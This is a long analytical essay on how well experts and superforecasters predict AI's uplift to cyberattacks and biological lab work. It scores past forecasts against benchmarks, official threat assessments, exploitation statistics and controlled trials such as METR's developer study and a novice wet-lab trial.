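A rain forecast can be checked against the next day's weather, but the median expert's 41% is a *conditional forecast*, which applies only if the imaginary study takes place and finds what the survey describes. If that doesn't happen, neither a quiet 2026 nor a disastrous one is evidence of whether the forecast was accurate.

The baseline forecast has the same problem, because it is for a world where AI stopped improving in 2025, and AI kept improving. Neither half of the comparison describes what happened, so no event in 2026 can show whether a 3.5-fold increase was right.

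Even if the study had happened, we would learn very little from one year. The median expert puts the probability of a year without a $10 billion worm at 59%, and the median superforecaster puts it at 85%. Such a year would therefore be only 1.4 times as likely under the superforecaster's forecast as under the expert's, which is weak evidence for choosing between them. It would also test only their forecasts of the risk with AI uplift, not their estimates of how much uplift increases that risk.

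The wording also makes the answers harder to interpret. A respondent who hears that a quarter of OC2 hackers can now write elite exploits learns that AI has become much more capable in general, and that states and defenders can use it too. The answer may therefore include the effects of that wider progress as well as the harm from OC2 hackers. The risk model assumes that defenders gain nothing from AI, whereas the direct question let respondents decide whether they gain anything.

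Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that most respondents' forecasts won't be scored, and that the lack of feedback and rewards for accuracy could make the forecasts worse. The lack of feedback also makes a superforecaster's record weaker evidence of accuracy here. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions, mostly about geopolitics, whose answers later became known, and part of their skill may come from years of finding out when they were wrong.

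Other surveys about AI have used the same design. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how fast AI progress would become, given various hypothetical test results. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert's estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths rose from 0.3% to 1.5%, given several hypothetical AI capabilities. That fivefold increase is as hard to verify as the one for worms.

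Researchers can partly avoid the problem by asking about a study that somebody is about to run. They can also ask the same question about several possible results, such as 5%, 25% and 50% of hackers succeeding, so that a real study's result is more likely to be close to one of them. Coherence checks don't require a real study, so they are particularly useful for conditional forecasts. They would catch a person who expects more damage from a 5% success rate than from a 25% one, but not a whole panel that expects ten times too much damage from both.

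### When the imaginary result would become real

Participants in the first wave also forecast when AI will achieve Elite Exploit Uplift, which will be easier to check over time. The report's summary gives a median of 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters, but its section on current and future AI models gives 2032 and 2030. Halstead and Righetti don't explain the difference. It seems unlikely that the forecasts were updated in the second wave, which they say covered only capability and willingness. The later dates appear in the fuller discussion, which attributes them to the first wave, but that isn't enough to show which pair is correct.

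Both pairs of dates soon began to look too late, which matters more than the one-year discrepancy. When respondents gave their dates, AI models were good at finding flaws in software but poor at turning them into working attacks. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 exploited a set of flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. In April 2026, Anthropic previewed its next major model for this kind of work, Claude Mythos, which produced 181 working exploits for the same flaws.

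Halstead and Righetti don't think Mythos met their standard. No single exploit that Anthropic described had all the features of an elite one, and the people using the model were experts with very large computing budgets, not lone OC2 hackers. Anthropic also hadn't released a version without strong safeguards. But Halstead and Righetti find it difficult to rule out that a freely downloadable model of the same strength would qualify, and they say the forecasts "now appear conservative", meaning too late. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reported that in June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months. That summer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra exploited a hardened browser and an operating-system kernel, which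 makes forecasts of around 2030 look even more conservative.

A respondent who was wrong about the date could still be right about the damage, because the damage questions told everyone to assume that the capability had already arrived. But the dates suggest that many respondents were describing a world they thought was at least four years away, and they may not have thought about it very hard. The dates may also never be scored cleanly, because Elite Exploit Uplift is defined by the result of a study that there are good reasons not to run. Someone would have to give a group of moderately skilled hackers a frontier model without safeguards and three months to write an elite exploit.

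## The forecasting record of security experts and AI forecasters

Respondents to Halstead and Righetti's survey expected AI to reach Elite Exploit Uplift around 2030, but within months that date looked too late. One bad forecast proves little about a group, since anyone who forecasts often will sometimes be wrong. A record over many questions is better evidence, and there are two standard ways to score such a record.

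### How to score a forecaster

The *Brier score* grades probabilities. For each forecast, the scorer takes the stated probability *p*, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and squares the difference. The forecaster's score is the average over all *N* forecasts:

*Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − outcome)²*

A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

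Suppose an analyst gives an 80% chance that a certain gang will attack a hospital this month, and a 30% chance that police will arrest its leader. The gang attacks and the police arrest nobody. The forecasts score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, for an average of 0.065. If the police had made the arrest, the second forecast would have scored 0.49 and the average would have been 0.265, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% twice.

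The score also depends on the questions. If none of a hundred disasters happens, a person who gave each a 1% chance scores 0.0001 and a person who gave each 5% scores 0.0025, both nearly perfect. It is therefore fairer to compare people who answered the same questions. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a now-closed public forecasting programme, ranked its participants by a relative version of the Brier score and left an archive of 298 scored questions.

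*Interval coverage*, which scores ranges instead of probabilities, is the share of a forecaster's ranges that contain the right answer. If an expert gives ten 90% ranges, about nine should contain it. If only five do, the ranges are probably too narrow, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly on ten unrelated questions only about once in 600 tries. Experts can raise their coverage by giving uselessly wide ranges, so performance weighting also rewards narrow ones.

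Nobody can score estimates of AI uplift in real attacks, because nobody can observe the uplift. Existing forecasting records cover related questions, such as how many software flaws the industry will find or how well a model will do on a benchmark.

### Security specialists

In *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk*, Douglas Hubbard and Richard Seiersen recommend that security teams practise calibration on general-knowledge questions. People whose 90% ranges miss the answer too often learn to widen them. But a good result on these questions doesn't show that people can judge their uncertainty about cyberattacks, or that they know why ransomware gangs fail.

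The numerical judgement that security specialists make most often is probably a severity rating. The usual system, CVSS, scores each flaw from 0 to 10. The score describes how serious the flaw is, and a flaw can be very serious without any attacker ever using it. In VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), the security company counted 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of the year, equal to 1.4% of the flaws recorded in that period. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, argues that teams can no longer keep up by working through severity scores. He recommends four questions from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency:

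- Can attackers reach the system from the internet?
- Is the flaw on a list of those already exploited?
- Can attackers fully automate the attack?
- Would they gain partial or full control?

Answering the second question means observing what attackers do instead of judging the flaw. An uplift panel can rarely do this. Its members see that a model can find severe flaws, but they have to guess how often criminals would bother to use them.

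A severity rating is not meant as a probability, so calling it a failed forecast would be unfair. Specialists do, however, forecast how many flaws the industry will record. Each publicly recorded flaw gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, and FIRST, an association of incident response teams, forecasts the yearly total. According to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), the count was more than 46% above FIRST's original forecast by the middle of 2026, and an updated forecast put the year's total at roughly 66,000. *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report from the end of September, gives a later projection of 96,000.

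Both forecasts were too low. Cornelißen cites two counts from mid-November, 97,664 and 100,222. The total was already about 50% above the mid-year update, with almost seven weeks of the year left.

Unlike any uplift panel, these forecasters had a clear definition, decades of data and a chance to revise halfway through the year. They still missed because the process that produces the numbers changed. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI-assisted searching accounts for most of the growth. Experts who estimate uplift from past attacks could go wrong for the same reason.

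Forecasters can do well when the trend holds. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked how many victims of data-leaking ransomware a regular report would count worldwide for August 2025. The crowd's final forecast put 82% on the correct range of 450 to 549. Forecasters could use news that arrived while the question was open, so this was easier than forecasting a year ahead. The programme was also open to the public, so its results don't show how well security specialists in particular forecast.

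The Swift Centre's *UK Ransomware forecasts* addressed a question closer to uplift. Its forecasters thought improvements in AI over the following months would not considerably increase the risk of ransomware. They gave wide ranges for the number of attacks because reporting is patchy and baseline data are limited. Even a complete count of British ransomware attacks wouldn't show whether the forecasters were right about AI.

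### Forecasts of AI capability

Forecasts about AI models are much easier to score. In 2022, 169 subject experts and superforecasters took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI later achieved.

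| Achievement | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the Olympiad forecast is scored as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters get a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts get 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1.

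The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but that may be because they expected faster progress in general, rather than because they understood AI better. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts expected more of it. The experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters forecast $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

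Individual forecasters also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions suited these rules because they concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The median of the group's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

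This matters for uplift estimates because superforecasters supplied most of the answers in the worm survey and ran the discussion in SaferAI's study. Their tournament record is good evidence that they handle probabilities well, but it is also a reason to expect their estimates of AI progress to be too low. An organiser can't fix this by adopting the most accurate short-run forecasters' view of the danger, because short-run accuracy in the tournament had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk.

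None of those four AI results concerned hacking, but a later survey included a security benchmark. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people, who answered between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with the results. Where the table gives two starting values, the second is the best score after OpenAI announced its o3 model during the survey.

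| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security challenges) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
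| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |

Among these benchmarks, the forecasts were least accurate for Cybench, which SaferAI used for half of its risk factors. The median respondent expected Cybench scores to rise by 27 points, but they rose by 47.

Half of these respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, so as a group they were not sceptical about AI. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, but they were not recruited for their knowledge of security.

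Their ranges were more reliable than their best guesses. On Cybench, their 80% ranges contained the result 70% of the time, so they were somewhat too narrow. But the 130 people who gave a valid range were all predicting the same number, so this is closer to one test than to 130. Across the survey's seven questions with ranges, coverage averaged about 77%, close to the 80% that people claimed.

Epoch AI read a few dozen written explanations to find out why the Cybench forecasts were too low. Some respondents said the benchmark looked hard, and they didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that does well on a hacking test attracts scrutiny. Respondents in the second group could have judged the technology correctly and still predicted too low a score because they misjudged how companies would behave.

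Forecasts for Cybench were too low, but some others have been too high, so it would be wrong to raise all forecasts of AI progress. Staff at the AI Futures Project, a research group known for expecting fast progress, forecast Cybench results better than most respondents. But the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that two of the three who shared their names did worst on RE-Bench, where they predicted too much progress. In its scenario AI 2027, the group predicted a score of 85% on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, according to its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

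The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings, which are a closer measure of uplift than benchmark scores. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise cybersecurity from low to medium, 65% that it would do the same for model autonomy, and 30% that it would raise chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high. OpenAI made all three changes. The forecasts' Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average is 0.26, no better than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time.

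Three questions are too few to judge how well anyone forecasts. They also tested whether respondents could predict OpenAI's verdict on its models, and that verdict is itself an expert judgement. If OpenAI overestimated the uplift, respondents who predicted its verdict would still have scored well.

### Official threat assessments

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has access to classified intelligence and publishes judgements about how AI will help attackers. It issued *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* in January 2024 and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025. Both use a British government scale that ties words to probabilities, in which "unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35% and "almost certain" means about 95% or more.

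In the first assessment, the NCSC graded uplift over two years for three classes of attacker. It expected "significant uplift" in phishing and similar deception for less-skilled attackers, though from a low base, and "minimal uplift" in malware and exploits for organised crime. Confusingly, "moderate uplift" ranks below plain "uplift". The grades also have no numbers attached, so nobody can say how much phishing would have had to improve for the NCSC to be right.

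Two of its other judgements are easier to check. The NCSC thought the more advanced uses of AI in cyber operations were unlikely before 2025, and as far as outsiders can tell, this held. The background to a RAND Forecasting Initiative question, *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), describes what researchers considered the first publicly known case of a Chinese state-sponsored group running most of an espionage campaign with AI. Anthropic disclosed the case in November 2025.

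The NCSC also expected work on malware and exploits to keep relying on human expertise in the near term. When Forescout, a security company, first tested AI models, 93% of them failed at developing exploits. A year later, half of the models it tested could write working exploits by themselves. The later test included Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, so the NCSC's judgement seems to have held for most of its two-year window and to have stopped holding at about the time the window closed. The NCSC had said that it was assuming no significant breakthrough in transformative AI, and had advised readers to keep reviewing that assumption.

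Its view changed considerably. In January 2024 it expected AI to help attackers mainly with social engineering (tricking people). By May 2025 it thought the most important development would come from finding and exploiting software flaws. Events in 2026 support the second view, so an organisation that had planned its defences around the first would have prepared for the wrong problem.

Of the 2025 judgements, the one about automation has held up worst. The NCSC called "the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" unlikely in the period to 2027, and said skilled attackers would have to stay involved. In the campaign that Anthropic disclosed six months later, AI did about 80% to 90% of the work and people did the rest, which is consistent with the judgement. By late 2026, however, GPT-6.2 Astra was reliably breaking through the UK AI Security Institute's simulated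 company network.

Whether the NCSC was wrong depends on what "development" means. If it means that the capability exists, the Astra result counts heavily against the judgement, and a 30% forecast of something that happened scores a poor 0.49. If it means that a real attacker carries out such an operation with no human help, the evidence against the judgement is much weaker, and a 30% forecast of something that didn't happen scores a decent 0.09.

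Many of the NCSC's more confident statements were hard to get wrong. Five of the six key judgements in the 2025 assessment contain "almost certainly", and one of those five is that AI will continue to make parts of cyber intrusions more effective. Attackers were already using AI, so this judgement would be correct if the existing trend simply continued.

A more informative NCSC judgement was that AI would almost certainly shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation. Only one of three measures in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives this some support. Among exploited flaws, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% to 23.4%, and the number exploited within 31 days stayed at about 200. The median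 may have fallen partly because there were so many new flaws, which would lower the average age of the flaws available to attack.

The NCSC's statements about harm are the hardest to score. In 2024 it said AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks. It later said in *Risk facing UK widely underestimated* that criminals were using AI to do this, but a second statement from the same organisation isn't an independent check. According to the 2024 assessment, increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks will show that attackers have made effective use of AI, but they wouldn't show this, since attacks can also increase because ransoms are high or more companies put vulnerable systems online. The NCSC says its 2025 assessment builds on the earlier one, but doesn't say which of the earlier judgements turned out to be right.

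### Recorded flaws and exploited flaws

The surge in newly recorded flaws in 2026 lets us roughly separate what AI can do from what attackers do with it. VulnCheck keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Garrity, who works there, found that the number of recorded flaws grew by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number of newly exploited flaws grew by 10%. An expert who predicted the surge in discoveries and assumed that exploitation would rise in proportion would have been right about capability but far too high on exploitation.

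Attackers had exploited flaws found with AI's help about as often as flaws in general. Of the 1,061 flaws that Garrity could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, they had exploited 14, or 1.3%. Garrity concludes that people have overhyped the danger relative to the evidence so far, though he leaves open whether the exploitation rate will rise as stronger models become more widely available.

The figures for the rest of the year are less reassuring. By November 13, according to Cornelißen, the share of recorded flaws that VulnCheck listed as exploited was still about 1.4%, but the number of exploited flaws had grown quickly along with the total. The list had reached 1,363 for the year, compared with 884 added in all of 2025 (VulnCheck, 2026). Per month, recorded flaws were arriving about 2.3 times as fast as in 2025, and exploited ones about 1.8 times as fast.

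Google's researchers count far fewer cases but also found an increase. Greig reports that they had identified 141 flaws disclosed and exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. So exploitation rose in 2026, but more slowly than discovery.

The size of the increase is uncertain. Zero Day Clock, a website that combines several lists, including VulnCheck's, counted only 674 newly listed flaws in the first eight months. Either the lists grew very quickly in the autumn or the two sources count differently.

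Zero Day Clock also avoids calculating the share of recorded flaws that are exploited. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which increases the number of recorded flaws, so the share can fall even if nothing about attackers has changed.

Delay can also lower the share, since attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its disclosure. Suppose they eventually exploit 2% of each year's flaws, half of them in the same year and half in the next. With 50,000 new flaws every year, the list grows by 1,000 a year, which is 2% of the new flaws. If the number of new flaws then jumps to 100,000, the list grows by 1,500 that year, with 1,000 from the new flaws and 500 from the old ones. The share drops to 1.5%, even though attackers will still eventually exploit 2% of each year's flaws. These invented numbers are close to the real ones for 2025 and 2026, so delay alone might explain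 most of the fall in the share. If it does, many of the 2026 flaws that attackers will exploit have not been exploited yet.

Even the number of exploited flaws is only a partial measure of harm. A flaw counts once whether attackers use it against one company or ten thousand. A third of the flaws on VulnCheck's list for the first half of 2026 were in systems for managing websites, many of them in WordPress add-ons. The number of these flaws on the list depends partly on how hard security companies look for attacks on such add-ons. The list also doesn't include the damage per attack.

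Forecasts of large-scale harm have been accurate so far, but the questions were easy. On the forecasting site Metaculus, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked whether an infrastructure disaster costing more than $1 billion in a G20 country would be widely attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The community gave it a 1% chance, and it didn't happen. In December 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether an AI-enabled attack by a state would significantly disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026. The threshold was fairly low, since a two-hour outage could qualify. The crowd's final forecast was 4%, and this didn't happen either.

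Two outcomes are too few to show that forecasters were right to go as low as 1% and 4%. Neither event happened, so both forecasts have excellent Brier scores, 0.0001 and 0.0016. If each event had really had a 10% chance and the two were unrelated, there would still have been an 81% chance that neither happened.

How the questions resolved also depended on what investigators could detect. RAND's could resolve as "yes" only if credible reports described the attack as AI-enabled and a recognised source linked it to a state. If a state had used AI in an attack without anyone noticing, the attack would have counted as a "no", and the forecasters would have got credit for it.

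## When experts predicted uplift and an experiment measured it

If experts predict the result of a controlled uplift study, we can compare their estimates with a measurement. The closest test comes from biology, where researchers studied whether language models help beginners do laboratory work that could be misused to make a virus.

### 77 forecasters and 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the non-profit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. Active Site randomly assigned 77 beginners to use the internet and the leading language models of the time, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory without a teacher. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

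The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares the predictions with what happened. The last column of the table shows the second figure divided by the first.

| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI | Multiplier |
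|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

The overall forecast for the AI group was about 5.2 times too high because of two errors. Forecasters expected 1.8 times as many beginners to succeed without AI as actually did. They also expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, but the measured ratio was 0.79, so their estimate of AI's effect was about 2.9 times too high. Correcting only the baseline would have lowered the forecast for the AI group from 27% to about 15%, still nearly three times the measured rate.

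Superforecasters came closest on the completion rates and virologists did worst. But the virologists' medians came closest on the multiplier, which risk models often need. They badly overestimated what beginners can do in a laboratory, which left less room in their forecasts for AI to help. An organiser choosing which experts to trust therefore has to decide which quantity matters.

The differences between the groups could also be due to chance. The clearest difference was between the virologists' forecasts for the AI group and everyone else's. A gap that large would appear about 6.5% of the time if the groups didn't really differ. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from the answers, the three groups came out in the same order more than 75% of the time. These results are suggestive, but 17 virologists are too few to conclude that specialists forecast badly.

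### How much nine successes can prove

Only nine people completed all three tasks: four of the 77 with AI and five of the 76 without. If each person with AI had had the forecast 27% chance, the probability of four or fewer successes would have been less than one in a million, so that forecast was plainly too high. The 12% forecast for the internet group is harder to reject, because a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time.

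The multiplier is even less certain. Hong and colleagues give it a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial can't rule out that AI doubled the success rate, as the median superforecaster expected. In a later analysis that pooled the trial's five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by about 1.4 (range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

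So the forecasters probably overestimated uplift, but the trial shows much more firmly that they overestimated how many beginners would succeed.

The reason for the small effect matters when applying the result elsewhere. If beginners failed because they lacked hands-on skill, better models might not help much. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this for the DNA task by reading laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials and only 12 had succeeded, which suggested that hands-on work was the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested and used wrong materials. Only 29 people had a combination of materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is a rate of 41%, compared with 21% in the original analysis.

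Bad advice from the models was therefore part of the obstacle, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The forecasters had lowered their expectations after learning the 2025 result. They predicted that 7% of an AI group would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These predictions may be too low, just as their original ones may have been too high.

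### Estimates of outbreak risk hardly moved

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Three months later they told the forecasters the trial's results and asked again. The median among the 65 people who replied fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The researchers write in their summary that most forecasters revised their estimates down slightly, but by their own counts 26 lowered their estimates, 30 didn't change them and nine raised them.

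Leaving a forecast unchanged after the trial could be reasonable. The trial tested beginners with 2025 models, while the question covered 2028 and included accidents in professional laboratories. Someone who thinks most of the danger comes from trained scientists would learn little about that danger from a trial of beginners.

The first round of answers shows that the estimates depended on much else too. A quarter of forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best gave a median of 0.18%, close to everyone else's. Forecasters could predict the trial well and still disagree about the risk.

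They did think a larger effect would matter. When asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeed, they raised the median risk from 0.3% to 0.7%. They thought a fivefold gain in skill would roughly double the harm. A cyber risk model in which damage rises in proportion to beginners' hacking success would rest on a much stronger assumption.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

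The other direct test involved programming. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR with 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

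METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the effect. They received detailed information about the trial and could earn up to $50 or $100 for an accurate answer. The table applies everyone's estimates to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists, in advance | 61 |
| Machine learning experts, in advance | 62 |
| Participants, in advance | 76 |
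| Participants, afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

All three groups got the direction of AI's effect wrong, including the participants, who knew the projects best. The participants were still fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer. The correlation between their expected and actual times was about 0.6, with or without AI. A security expert could likewise know very well which attacks are hard and still misjudge how much a model helps.

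Participants still misjudged AI's effect after doing the work, perhaps because nobody does the same task twice under the same conditions. A programmer who finishes in two hours with AI has to guess how long the task would have taken without it. Screen recordings showed that participants using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, but spent additional time writing prompts, waiting, and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

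Becker and colleagues warn against applying the slowdown to programming in general. The developers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects were large and old, with strict quality standards. AI could still have saved time on new or unfamiliar code. The measured effect is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% more time, but even a 2% slowdown is far from a 38% saving.

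### Newer tools and self-reports

METR started a second trial in August 2025 and soon had trouble finding people willing to work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting data as an unreliable guide to how much AI was helping. For work that would take 100 minutes without AI, ten programmers from the first trial now took about 82 minutes with it, and 47 new ones took about 96. Both confidence intervals run from a clear time saving to a 9% increase in time.

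The true saving was probably larger, because the trial missed some of the people and tasks for which AI was most useful. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to turn down the work.

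If the returning programmers really were about 18% faster, the 20% saving they wrongly reported earlier in the year was roughly correct by the end of it. The numbers are too uncertain to establish this, but they illustrate how a forecast that is wrong about today's models can still hold for the models available a few months later.

Surveys avoid the recruitment problem by asking people what they think AI does for them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI to do tasks they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the effort. Similarly, an attacker who uses AI to write more malicious code may not make proportionally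 more money.

Respondents also thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The two groups were different people doing different work, so the gap doesn't prove that respondents exaggerated. But METR examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

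METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. They may have learned from the first trial to distrust their impressions, or they may have overcorrected.

In the biology trial, participants with AI became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that it was helping them, while those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped. Cyber panelists who estimate uplift from a model they have never used for an attack are in much the same position as the group without AI.

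METR has since tried a design in which no one has to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave all participants eight hours to make the same program run faster and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This pilot measures how much the newer model helps compared with the older one, not compared with no AI. That may be the more useful comparison for a company about to release a new model, since attackers already have the old ones.

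### Forecasting trials in general

Forecasters have also been too optimistic about trials unrelated to AI. Political scientists asked 280 academics, students and policy researchers to forecast the results of a trial in Pakistan in which provincial politicians sent voters recorded phone messages. The messages had no detectable effect on voters' opinions, and the average forecasts were often more than five times the measured effects. Before predicting how many voters would respond, some forecasters learned that a pilot had also found no effect. Those new to the subject lowered their predictions by 16 percentage points, but those who considered themselves familiar with it didn't lower theirs.

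Researchers usually run a trial because they hope the treatment works, and forecasters may pick up that hope from the trial's description. In economics, about half of trials find no effect. A panel predicting the result of an uplift trial could start from that rate and then consider how this trial differs.

Experts also have trouble predicting how far a result will carry over to a new setting. Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope varied the participants and the task in a simple button-pushing experiment, and asked 70 behavioural experts to predict how much the results would change. According to Chicago Booth Review, the results stayed similar, and Pope describes the experts' record as mixed at best. Moving from a biology laboratory to a computer network is a far bigger change than any in that study, so any view about which findings carry over from one to the other deserves some doubt.

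### What carries over to cyberattacks

Hacking, unlike laboratory biology, needs no manual skill. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that on biology tasks done entirely on a computer, beginners with AI did significantly better than the control group on nearly all tasks and beat experts on several. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, reports that the beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the control group. Experts who predicted a large effect on these tasks would have been right.

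Working on a computer doesn't guarantee that AI will help, though. METR's programmers worked on computers too, and AI slowed them down, partly because they already knew their own code so well. Attackers usually face systems that somebody else built, which is closer to the unfamiliar code where Becker and colleagues thought AI could help. An elite state team that has studied one target for years may be more like METR's programmers.

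Feedback is also faster in programming. A beginner in the laboratory may wait days to learn that the cells have died, whereas a faulty program usually fails within seconds, and the user can paste the error message into the model. In a real attack, however, a failed attempt can alert the defenders, which may make it harder to try again.

Experts could underestimate the effect of autonomous agents, although they overestimated the effect of AI in the biology trial and METR's first trial. In both trials, a person had to ask the model for help, judge its answer and act on it. The experts may have had a fair idea of what the model knew but overestimated how well people would use it. In the computer-based biology study, models working alone often outperformed beginners working with models. The beginners were therefore limiting what the models could do, and an agent that does the whole job removes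 that limit.

In a RAND cyber trial, participants almost never solved the harder challenges, even with chatbots from 2025. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), RAND's Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent, running models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20, with prompts that contained no real security knowledge. Dividing experts' forecasts by five, as the biology trial might suggest, would have made a forecast for these agents much less accurate.

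Forecasts of what the agents can do have tended to be too low. In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cyber task a model can complete reliably was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute's February 2026 estimate was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year, and that newer models have beaten earlier projections. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, though its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never solved it.

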